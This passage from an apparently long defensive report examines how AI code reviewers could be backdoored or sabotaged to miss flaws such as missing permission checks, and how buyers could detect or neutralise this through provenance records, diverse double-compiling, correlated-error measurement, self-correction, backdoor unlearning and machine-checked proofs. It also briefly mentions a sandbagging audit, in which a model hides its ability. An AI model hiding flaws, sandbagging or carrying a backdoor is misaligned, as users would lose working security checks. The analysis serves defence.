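3. Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

The third method relies on a coin-flipping protocol. In a simplified version, three servers choose the digits 7, 4 and 6, which add up to 17, and everyone uses the last digit, 7. If one server chooses its digit at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other two choose. Each server has to commit to its choice before seeing the others, for example by publishing a hash of it. (Real protocols use long numbers, because anyone could work out a single digit from its hash.)

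Supplying the numbers is simplest when a model has one client. The shared method might be better for a code reviewer with thousands of customers, because no customer would have to trust another to choose the numbers. A trainer that chooses its own seed could try many and keep a favourable one, as people once suspected the NSA of doing with the NIST curves.

The same precaution would stop the newer backdoor in deep networks. Bogdanov and colleagues change only how the trainer generates the random numbers for the first layer, so a trainer who could not choose those numbers could not plant the secret. But checking the random numbers would not protect against poisoned data. If the declared data contains poisoned examples, an honest repeat of the training will reproduce the weakness.

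### A backdoor as proof of ownership

Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a beneficial use for their backdoor. If only the trainer knows a secret about the model, knowing the secret can show who trained it. This mark is part of the weights, so someone who copies the model can't simply leave it behind, as they could with an ordinary signature that is separate from the weights.

The secret is a list of numbers that the trainer can use as an input. Anyone can check a claim of ownership by running the model once on an input of all zeros and once on the secret input, then accepting the claim if the two outputs are unusually close. For an outsider, finding an input that passes is as hard as the lattice problem behind the backdoor. The check needs only black-box access, so it could work on a copy that someone else is running on a private server.

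Once the trainer reveals the secret, anyone who has seen it can make the same claim. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they know a secret without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because the check is simple.

The mark works only for networks that meet the theorem's three constraints, which current language models generally do not. It also does not show that a model is unaltered. Someone could change the later layers and the check would still pass, as long as those layers did not stretch distances so much that the two outputs moved far apart. A hash reveals any change but, unlike the mark, does not identify who trained the model.

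The ownership secret is a further problem for anyone worried about a weakened tool, because it is also the backdoor key. A trainer who can prove ownership can therefore produce the misleading inputs described earlier. A buyer who accepted the proof would learn who made the model and that its maker had a backdoor.

### When the records are accurate and the tool is weakened

Suppose a developer deliberately trains a code reviewer to ignore missing permission checks. The data log lists the training examples, two managers approve the release, and the company signs the weights. Hardware confirms that the signed model is the one answering. All of these records are accurate, but the reviewer still ignores missing permission checks.

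Provenance shows who made a tool and whether it has changed, but not whether its maker was honest or its data was clean. Similarly, knowing that Dual EC's points came from the NSA did not show whether the agency had kept the secret number. A repeated training run can also have the same weakness as the original if both use compromised software, such as a compiler.

Good records can still narrow the list of suspects. If the weights match a hash recorded in March, nobody altered them in April. Records can also help trace a suspicious gap in what a tool detects. Suppose the developer has kept 1,000 successive versions of a code-review tool, and the latest ignores missing permission checks. An investigator can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. If the gap persisted once it appeared, about ten rounds of testing would identify the version that introduced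 it. The logs for that version would show which data, settings and accounts to investigate.

### Proposed standards and the rules for auditors

Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They found no framework for protecting AI models from tampering comparable to an existing report by the research organisation RAND on protecting them from theft. Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government:

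- **Practice attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI developers' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models.
- **Voluntary standards.** NIST would publish technical guidance on protecting AI systems throughout their development.
- **Shared warnings.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies exchange information about threats.
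- **Research.** Government research agencies would start programmes on detecting tampered models, securing the systems used to build them, and safely using models that may be compromised.

The practice attacks follow a 1997 precedent, in which an NSA team exposed weaknesses in military networks using only publicly available tools. The attempts to poison models would use separate test equipment, because corrupting a real training run could cost millions. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to participate.

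The proposed standards would have three levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. These range from about ten people with up to $1 million at the lowest level to 1,000 people with nearly $1 billion at the highest. The standards would cover data records, signed model versions, approval by more than one person, and proof to users of which model and system prompt they are using. With such standards, the buyer of a code reviewer could ask for specific evidence of security rather than a general promise. But Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures would slow developers down and that the highest level depends on technology that is not yet mature.

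The White House has taken a more general approach. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, and an internal team to check those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

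An auditor could use this role to examine data logs, signed checkpoints and release approvals. But the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not specify which records an auditor must see or how to test for a hidden weakness. The accord also creates no new legal requirements.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before those standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

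The accord also raises the question of who checks the auditors. Desai (2026) asks this in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece that describes a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

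## Comparing independent tools

A buyer who cannot be sure that a tool's maker is honest can run a second tool from a different maker and compare the results. This works well against a form of compiler sabotage that security experts long presumed nobody could counter. A compiler translates source code, which programmers write and read, into an executable, the instructions that a computer runs.

### A hidden change in a compiler

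*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how to hide a change in a compiler so that it appears nowhere in the source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, did this to its C compiler. The compiler was itself written in C, so it compiled its own new versions.

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that worked for any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change.
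2. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. Thompson compiled this version once, installed the executable, and deleted both changes from the source code.

After that, the compiler's source code was clean, but the altered compiler inserted both changes into every new compiler it built from that source. The login program kept its secret password "with no trace in source anywhere". Recompiling everything did not help, because the only compiler available was the altered one.

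Thompson tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this clue, which a more careful attacker would not have left, and experimented until the self-copying part broke. Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what was happening.

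A weakened AI code reviewer could pass on its weakness in a similar way if its developers used it to check the code for its next version, because it might miss the change that would weaken that version.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect Thompson's trick with a second compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short post in 1998, but nobody had worked out its conditions or proved that it was sound. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's makers say that they used it to compile its own source code. The examiner then takes four steps:

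1. Compile the suspect's source code with the suspect itself, and check that the result is identical to the suspect. An altered compiler can pass this check, but a failure warns the examiner that some detail of the original process is missing.
2. Compile the same source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler, the "stage 1" compiler.
3. Compile the same source code again, this time with the stage 1 compiler. The result is the "stage 2" compiler.
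4. Compare the stage 2 compiler with the suspect, bit by bit.

The stage 1 compiler normally contains different instructions from the suspect because a different compiler produced it. But both come from the same source code, so they should behave the same way if nobody has tampered with the suspect. Similarly, two compilers might translate a program that adds 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions would print 4. In Wheeler's method, the program is itself a compiler and its output is an executable, so the stage 1 compiler and an untampered suspect should produce identical executables from the same source code. If the suspect contains Thompson's changes, the stage 2 compiler will lack them and the comparison will fail.

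Wheeler proved that, under certain conditions, a match means the suspect does what its source code specifies. The source code must describe a deterministic compiler, one that always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler must translate that source code correctly and must not contain a hidden change that affects the test. Wheeler also tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large and widely used C compiler. The method exposed a change that had been deliberately planted in another of the four, a small compiler.

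A mismatch is less informative because it shows only that at least one condition failed, which could be due to tampering or to a difference in how the examiner set up the test. A match does not show that the compiler is harmless. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-tracking code to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that double-compiling would not typically catch this kind of behaviour. A match makes the source code worth reading, but someone still has to read it to find such behaviour.

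An attacker would have to alter both compilers to defeat the method. The defender chooses the second one, and can do so after the attack. Wheeler points out that this second compiler can be slow, lack features that ordinary users need, or even be kept secret from everyone outside the project.

The two compilers also need to be different enough. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, checked it on three operating systems with three versions of GCC, and later with another compiler, and got identical results every time. Wheeler welcomed the work but thought it added only limited confidence, because the systems used for the checks shared so many components.

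### Why the method does not transfer to AI reviewers

Wheeler's method depends on checking whether two files are identical, which is easy. Deciding whether two different programs always behave alike is far harder, and no general procedure can do it for every pair. Earlier proposals for using a second compiler missed the advantage of comparing files exactly.

Two AI code reviewers from different makers have different weights, and an examiner cannot use one to rebuild the other from source code. Even repeating one model's training on ordinary hardware may give slightly different weights, as explained earlier. A customer can only compare the two reviewers' reports on the same code. The reports may differ for harmless reasons, and if neither reviewer reports a problem, both may be wrong. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence if they rarely make the same mistakes.

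### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same question when they tried to make software more reliable by writing it several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. If one of three versions fails on an input, the other two can outvote it as long as they don't fail on that input too. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that interest has revived now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

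*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on one million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

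Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. All the common faults in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so working in separate locations did not prevent them. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the task were hardest.

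Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small task, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not show that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

In two earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an answer was correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not detect errors that both versions shared. A customer who treats agreement between two AI reviewers as proof makes the same assumption.

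### How often two tools miss the same flaw

False agreement occurs when two tools both accept something that is wrong, such as a file with a missing permission check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to calculate how common it is:

FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two code reviewers, the symbols have these meanings:

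- **FA** is the share of flaws that both tools miss.
- **p₁** and **p₂** are the two tools' miss rates. A tool with 90% recall has a miss rate of 10%, or 0.1.
- **r** is the error correlation. It is 0 if knowing that one tool missed a flaw does not help predict whether the other missed it, and it rises as the tools' misses fall more often on the same flaws.

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected if the tools' errors were independent. The rest of the formula adds the overlap that comes from the tools' tendency to miss the same flaws.

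Suppose one tool misses 10% of flaws and the other misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.3, the calculation is:

0.005 + 0.3 × √0.09 × √0.0475 ≈ 0.025

Together the tools then miss about 2.5% of flaws, five times as many as if their misses were independent. The figure cannot exceed 5%, the better tool's own miss rate, and with these miss rates it reaches that limit at a correlation of about 0.69.

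| Error correlation | Flaws that both tools miss, out of 1,000 | Flaws that only the better tool misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | About 25 | About 25 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0 |

The last column shows how much adding the weaker tool helps. At a correlation of 0.3, that tool reports only about half of the 50 flaws the better tool misses.

Current code reviewers miss far more than 5% or 10% of some kinds of flaw. In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, Claude Code missed 64% of use-after-free flaws and Codex missed 60%. If two tools with those miss rates made independent errors, 38% of these flaws would get past both. A correlation of 0.3 would raise this only to 45%. For flaws like these, a customer would gain more from a second tool with much better recall than from one whose errors are merely less correlated.

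### Shared errors in language models

Two studies from 2025 found that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

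Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who used both models because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing from the second.

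*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions did not seem to explain this. All of these models are now old, and the study shows a trend among them but does not measure current ones.

Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect guide to code review. Two models can choose different wrong answers to a question, but two tools that miss a flaw fail in the same way, by not reporting it. A buyer needs to know how often the tools miss the same flaw, but Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong.

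Gorbett and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They had 15 public models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge the same claims as true or false. In the main comparison, they read each model's judgement from its internal activity, using probes trained to distinguish true claims from false ones. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% within a family.

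With a second type of probe, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason false agreement didn't fall is that correlation accounts for only about half of it. The other half comes from the models' individual error rates, which mixing families does not improve. Two of the five families also contained just one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families still reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with the first type of probe and had no effect with the second.

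The choice of models mattered much more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. Gorbett and colleagues therefore advise choosing a second model by measuring its accuracy and the errors it shares with the first on realistic cases. A buyer of a code-review tool could plant flaws in code and count how many both tools miss.

How often the models answered yes also affected the results. When the researchers used the models' own yes-or-no answers, false agreement was 30.2%, largely because the models accepted too many claims. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that the models answered yes as often as the first type of probe, false agreement fell to 13.3%, still above the probes' 9.1%. Similarly, if two makers each tune their code reviewer to comment rarely, the two tools could miss many of the same flaws simply because each misses so many.

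Adding more models may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two. None of these studies measured the correlation between code reviewers, so the 0.3 in the examples above is only illustrative.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires the right answers, which a customer rarely has for code already in use. Gorbett and colleagues measure part of it without them by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and asking the models about each separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, and nobody needs to know which one is false. The share of pairs in which this happens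 is called the consistency floor, because false agreement must be at least that common.

In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so nobody can distinguish them from correct ones without an answer key. The researchers proved that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the same answers without further assumptions about which claims are true.

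After adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the dataset. It revealed much less for the probes on most datasets. Training the probes on both claims in each pair had encouraged them to answer consistently.

A customer could check code reviewers that answer questions for contradictions by asking each one whether a function checks permissions and, in a separate session, whether it fails to. But an altered reviewer that consistently answered that the check was present would pass, so the method is better at exposing careless errors than deliberate ones. It also fails if the two questions are not opposites, which can easily happen when the code checks permissions in some situations but not others.

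Customers with access to the weights could look for shared errors where the models seem least certain. Gorbett and colleagues examined the tenth of jointly accepted claims on which the probes were least confident. About 23% of these were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Focusing on these claims would let a human reviewer find more than twice as many errors in the same time.

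### When someone causes the miss on purpose

If someone sabotages the first tool so that it never reports a missing permission check, p₁ is 1 for that kind of flaw. The second part of the formula becomes zero, so false agreement equals p₂ and the tools' usual error correlation no longer matters. An unaltered second tool with 80% recall on missing permission checks will still report 80% of them. If the same person has altered both tools this way, neither will report any.

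Wheeler makes a related distinction to explain why Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine double-compiling. Two programmers may easily make the same mistake by accident. But Thompson's change took clever programming and served one specific purpose, so a second compiler is extremely unlikely to contain it unless someone put it there.

An attacker might not need to tamper with the second tool if it is already bad at finding the chosen type of flaw. In tests by Li and colleagues, Codex reported only 2 of 11 command injection flaws. It would have given little protection to a customer who relied on it to catch those flaws after their main reviewer had been altered to ignore them.

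A second tool is particularly useful against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Random testing will almost never produce the trigger, but an attacker who wants to exploit the backdoor has to put the trigger in real code. An unaffected second tool still has its usual chance of reporting the flaw in that code. An investigator can then change details of the code one at a time to find out what stopped the first tool from reporting the flaw.

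This protection depends on whether one party could have altered both tools. Suppose each of two tools has a 1% chance of having been altered to miss a certain flaw. If the risks are independent, the chance that both have this weakness is one in 10,000. If half of each tool's risk comes from a model that they share, the chance rises to about one in 200. Tools with different brand names may still share a model, because companies often build their products on someone else's. Li and colleagues, for example, ran Codex and several specialised detectors on the same model, GPT-5.4.

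| What the two tools share | Who could weaken both |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | Its developer, or an insider there |
| Public training data | Anyone whose text ends up in both training sets |
| A model whose outputs both tools learned from | Whoever can alter that model |
| A hosting company or distributor | Anyone who can replace the copies stored there |
| The software that compares their findings | Whoever maintains it |

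Shared data and models are hard to avoid. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and ready-made models that AI development relies on. But some shared sources are more dangerous than others. In the experiments described earlier, people who could only place text on websites had much less effect on AI judges than people who controlled the training data.

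Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, is easy to overlook because the two models may have different designs and owners. A new code reviewer trained on an older one's reports may learn to miss the same flaws. A buyer would need to ask which model each tool runs on, which models' outputs its developer used in training, and who hosts it.

The buyer also chooses the second tool and can choose it late, an advantage Wheeler identified for compilers. Someone who weakens a popular code reviewer does not know which other tools its thousands of customers will use to check it. A customer could keep the choice private or change it from time to time.

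### What a disagreement shows

When one tool reports a flaw and another does not, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement does not show which one, or whether anyone tampered with it. The tool that did not report the flaw may have missed it through ordinary error, or the other may have raised a false alarm.

Engineers who use two programs in a safety system plan for disagreements between them. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on separate processors. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects after a short delay and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. The equivalent in code review is to hold the change until someone has examined the reported flaw.

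Whoever judges disagreements between the tools should not work for either tool's maker or be able to alter either tool. Otherwise an insider who had weakened one tool could dismiss the other's findings as false alarms. Where possible, the judge should settle the question with a demonstration. For example, if an ordinary user can log in and export data that only administrators should see, the permission check is missing, whatever the tools reported.

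Asking a third AI model to decide is quicker but less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model at 71% and a more capable Llama model at 67%. A third model that misses the same problems as the silent tool would probably agree with that tool.

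### The cost of false alarms

Suppose two tools review 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain a flaw. Each tool reports 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the clean changes, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 32 of the flawed changes and 162 of the clean ones. Someone has to examine 194 disagreements, and only one in six involves a real flaw. The Forescout researchers mentioned earlier spent about 15 minutes validating each candidate. At that rate, the work would take nearly 50 hours.

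Altering a tool to miss one kind of flaw would barely change the total number of disagreements. If ten of the flawed changes are missing a permission check, two unaltered tools would disagree about three of the ten on average. If someone had altered the first tool to ignore this flaw, the tools would disagree about eight, and the five extra disagreements would be hard to notice among almost 200.

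The pattern is much clearer if the customer records each confirmed flaw by type. The second tool would have found eight missing permission checks and the first none. If the eight cases are unrelated, an unaltered tool with 80% recall would miss all of them only about three times in a million. As with capture-recapture, the customer can do this without planting any flaws, but will not discover a type of flaw that both tools ignore.

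To save time, a customer might tell programmers about a flaw only when both tools report it. The cheapest version of GitHub's reviewer uses a similar rule, as described earlier. Requiring agreement removes most false alarms, but it also lets someone who alters one tool suppress the other's findings. The table compares four rules for tools with the same recall and false alarm rate as above, again assuming independent errors.

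| When programmers see a report | Recall, no tool altered | Recall on a kind of flaw that one tool ignores | Clean changes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two tools reports a flaw | 96% | 80% | 19% |
| Both of two tools report it | 64% | 0% | 1% |
| Any of three tools reports it | 99% | 96% | 27% |
| At least two of three tools report it | 90% | 64% | 3% |

A customer could also show programmers only the findings that both tools report, and have a security specialist examine a random fifth of the rest. In the example above, this would reduce the checking from nearly 50 hours to about 10. But the customer would need about five times as many changes to collect the same evidence that one tool was ignoring missing permission checks, and most flaws that only one tool reported would go unexamined.

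## Protection that does not depend on finding the weakness

Comparing tools helps only if someone notices that one of them keeps missing the same kind of flaw. Other defences don't need anyone to notice. Some aim to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it, and others give customers evidence they can check, so they don't have to trust the tool.

### Self-correction

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing an undetectable backdoor to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan worked on both this paper and the 2022 proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

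Their method builds on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s for programs that are right on most inputs and wrong on a few. It requires a known rule that connects the true answer for one input with the true answers for others. Suppose the true answer f(x) is the last two digits of 3x. Then, for any number r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

as long as all the arithmetic is modulo 100, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 99.

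Suppose a model gives the right answer for 90 of the 100 possible inputs, but its trainer has made it answer 0 for the input 20, where the true answer, f(20), is 60. A user who wants f(20) picks r at random, asks about 20 + r and r instead of 20, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

| r | Model's answer for 20 + r | Model's answer for r | Difference, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 53 | 93 | 60 |
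| 45 | 95 | 35 | 60 |
| 12 | 96 | 40 (should be 36) | 56 |

The most common result, 60, is correct. An attempt can fail only if the model is wrong about one of the two random inputs, which happens at most 20% of the time. With 15 attempts, the chance that most of them fail is at most about one in 240.

This works because 20 + r is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, so it contains no hint that the user cares about 20. The trainer could defeat the method only by making the model wrong on a large share of inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

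The simple rule can fail when inputs are measurements within a fixed range, because x + r may fall outside that range. For linear functions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspect input. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. For example, suppose the suspect input is 4. If the model answers 20 for 6 and 26 for 8, extending the line gives 14 for 4. The user repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median result.

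Extending a line also magnifies small errors. If the model's answers for 6 and 8 could each be off by 0.1, the result for 4 could be off by 0.3. The problem gets worse the more measurements each input contains.

| True answers are close to | What the method produces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of *n* measurements | One corrected answer at a time | Errors can grow 20*n* times, or 200 times for ten measurements |
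| A polynomial of degree *d* | One corrected answer at a time, from *d* + 1 points on a line | Errors can grow (*nd*²)^*d* times, ignoring constants, or 1,600 times for ten measurements and degree 2 |
| A function of yes-or-no inputs built only from strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | A complete clean model | The user needs some correctly labelled examples |

In each case, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the result is essentially what the user would have got from a clean model, whatever the trainer did. The method needs only black-box access, so it works even against backdoors that nobody can detect. The proofs assume that the suspect model is accurate on typical inputs, which the user can test. They also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the true answers belong to one of these families, which the user may have to take on trust.

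The researchers prove that if the true answers follow no pattern, correcting a suspect model saves no work over training a new one. Code review may not be that difficult a case, but nobody knows a suitable rule for it. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically finds such rules for mathematical functions, including the sigmoid, a common component of neural networks. The sigmoid is defined by a short formula, but no formula uses the answers for random other files to determine whether a given file is missing a permission check.

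Joining the suspect file to a random one would not help, because the joined file still contains all the suspect code, along with any trigger. The number 20 + r, by contrast, hides the 20 completely.

### Adding random noise

A simpler defence is to give the model several slightly altered copies of an input and average its answers. In the earlier loan example, the bank could add a random amount of up to $500 to the loan request in each copy. The special final digits of $20,013 would disappear, and a model without the weakness should give almost the same answer for $20,000 and $20,300.

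Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that this kind of averaging neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. It takes only a few extra queries and reduces accuracy only slightly if the true answers change gradually from one input to the next.

But they warn that the defence fails if the trainer anticipates the noise. The trainer could design a backdoor that relies on changes larger than the noise, and the researchers' own signature-based backdoor would survive with a slight modification. The bank could add more noise, but if it changed each request by up to $50,000, the model's decisions would be useless for honest customers too.

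Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe how a trainer who wants to help one customer can make the model wrong on every application that closely resembles that customer's. All the noisy copies then get the wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. Self-correction avoids this because it draws its random questions from the whole range of inputs.

Adding noise to a code reviewer's input might mean renaming variables or removing comments before each review. That could destroy some triggers, but an attacker who expected it could choose one that survives. This would not help with a reviewer that never reports missing permission checks.

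### Further training

In the sandbagging auditing game, training on a single correct answer restored much of one model's hidden ability. Perhaps a developer could also repair a weakened reviewer with more training, without knowing what was wrong with it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that further training can fail to remove a backdoor. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change to it would affect the model's errors. The paper shows how to add enough redundancy to any neural network that changing any single weight has no effect on its answers. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, including any backdoor. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original, is of similar size and has one extra layer.

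A buyer who tried to teach such a network something new would notice that it never learned anything, so the theorem does not describe a very practical way to hide a weakness. But it does show that a weakness can, in principle, survive further training.

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, added backdoor removal to its goals in 2022. One of its methods, selective amnesia, retrains a model on randomly labelled examples until it forgets both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it on a small set of correct examples to restore the task. The programme scored such methods by multiplying the share of the attack's success rate they removed by the share of accuracy they kept. For example, a method that cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76% would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

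Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. They describe most existing methods as improvised and easy for an attacker to break by adapting. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

Small details can also decide whether a method works. *TARE* (2026) reports on a defence that trains a suspect model to imitate a cleaned "teacher" copy. The defence at first removed none of 14 backdoors, because the researchers' preparation of the teacher had left its own backdoor intact. With a better teacher, it removed 13. The researchers also found that their clean repair data overlapped with the data behind the poisoned examples, which had made removal look easier and more reliable than it was.

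Two studies from June 2026 are more encouraging. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) covers six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each. The triggers made the models switch language, change tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat a fixed sentence. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other triggers.

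Removing one backdoor often suppressed several more. In one model with 8 billion parameters, training away the switch to German also stopped the switch to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence usually still worked almost every time after another was removed. Training for the same time on clean text alone, about 84 million tokens, removed none of the backdoors.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used the same effect as a defence. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. This substantially weakened an unknown backdoor already in the model and left the model about as useful as before. The unknown triggers included a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. All the backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests, and the known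 and unknown triggers produced similar changes in the model's internal activity.

The developer of a code reviewer might try this by planting a dummy backdoor that hides missing permission checks and then training it away. Neither study tested a backdoor that suppresses a report, so nobody knows whether the method would work here. Iwahana and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, so the developer would have to guess which kind of flaw the attacker wants hidden. Every trigger Bouger and colleagues used consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such phrases.

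A developer who tried any of these treatments would also struggle to tell whether it had worked. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. Some methods, such as the removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), can't even be used without knowing the trigger.

### Machine-checked proofs

A customer can ask an auditing tool for evidence that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw, instead of repairing the tool. The strongest such evidence is a machine-checked proof. This is a complete mathematical argument that the program has some property, written so that another program, the proof checker, can verify every step.

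Suppose a program adds up ten numbers stored in positions 0 to 9, and the customer wants to know that it never reads outside those positions. The program keeps a counter, i, which starts at 0. While i is less than 10, the program reads position i and then adds 1 to i. A proof could go as follows:

1. The counter starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative.
2. The program reads a position only after confirming that i is less than 10.
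3. Every read is therefore from a position between 0 and 9.

The statement "i is between 0 and 9" is true every time the program is about to read a number. Programmers call such a statement an invariant. The proof of this invariant covers every possible run, including those that no one tests.

For permission checks, the property might be that the program never exports data unless the user is an administrator. A weakened AI reviewer could safely write the proof, because if a permission check were missing, the property would be false and a sound proof checker would reject any attempt to prove it. The reviewer could still fail to produce a proof, but the customer would then know that the code needed another look.

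The customer must still trust the checker, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. But the core of a checker can be small enough for a specialist to read in full, which nobody can do with the billions of weights in an AI reviewer. The core of HOL Light, a long-established checker, is only a few hundred lines of code. Checking the proof again with a separately written checker reduces the risk further.

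A more serious limit is that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. If the property includes exporting data but not printing it, the proof will not reveal a missing check on the print function. The property could also rely on a function that is supposed to identify administrators but accepts everyone. If the AI reviewer writes the property as well as the proof, a person has to read the property and confirm it is the right one.

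### Testable invariants and Code-Augur

Some tools state their assumptions in a form that other software can test, which provides weaker evidence that is easier to obtain. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) describe such a system of AI agents in *CODE-AUGUR*. They point out that when an ordinary agent reports no bugs, nobody can tell whether the code is sound or the agent relied on a false assumption.

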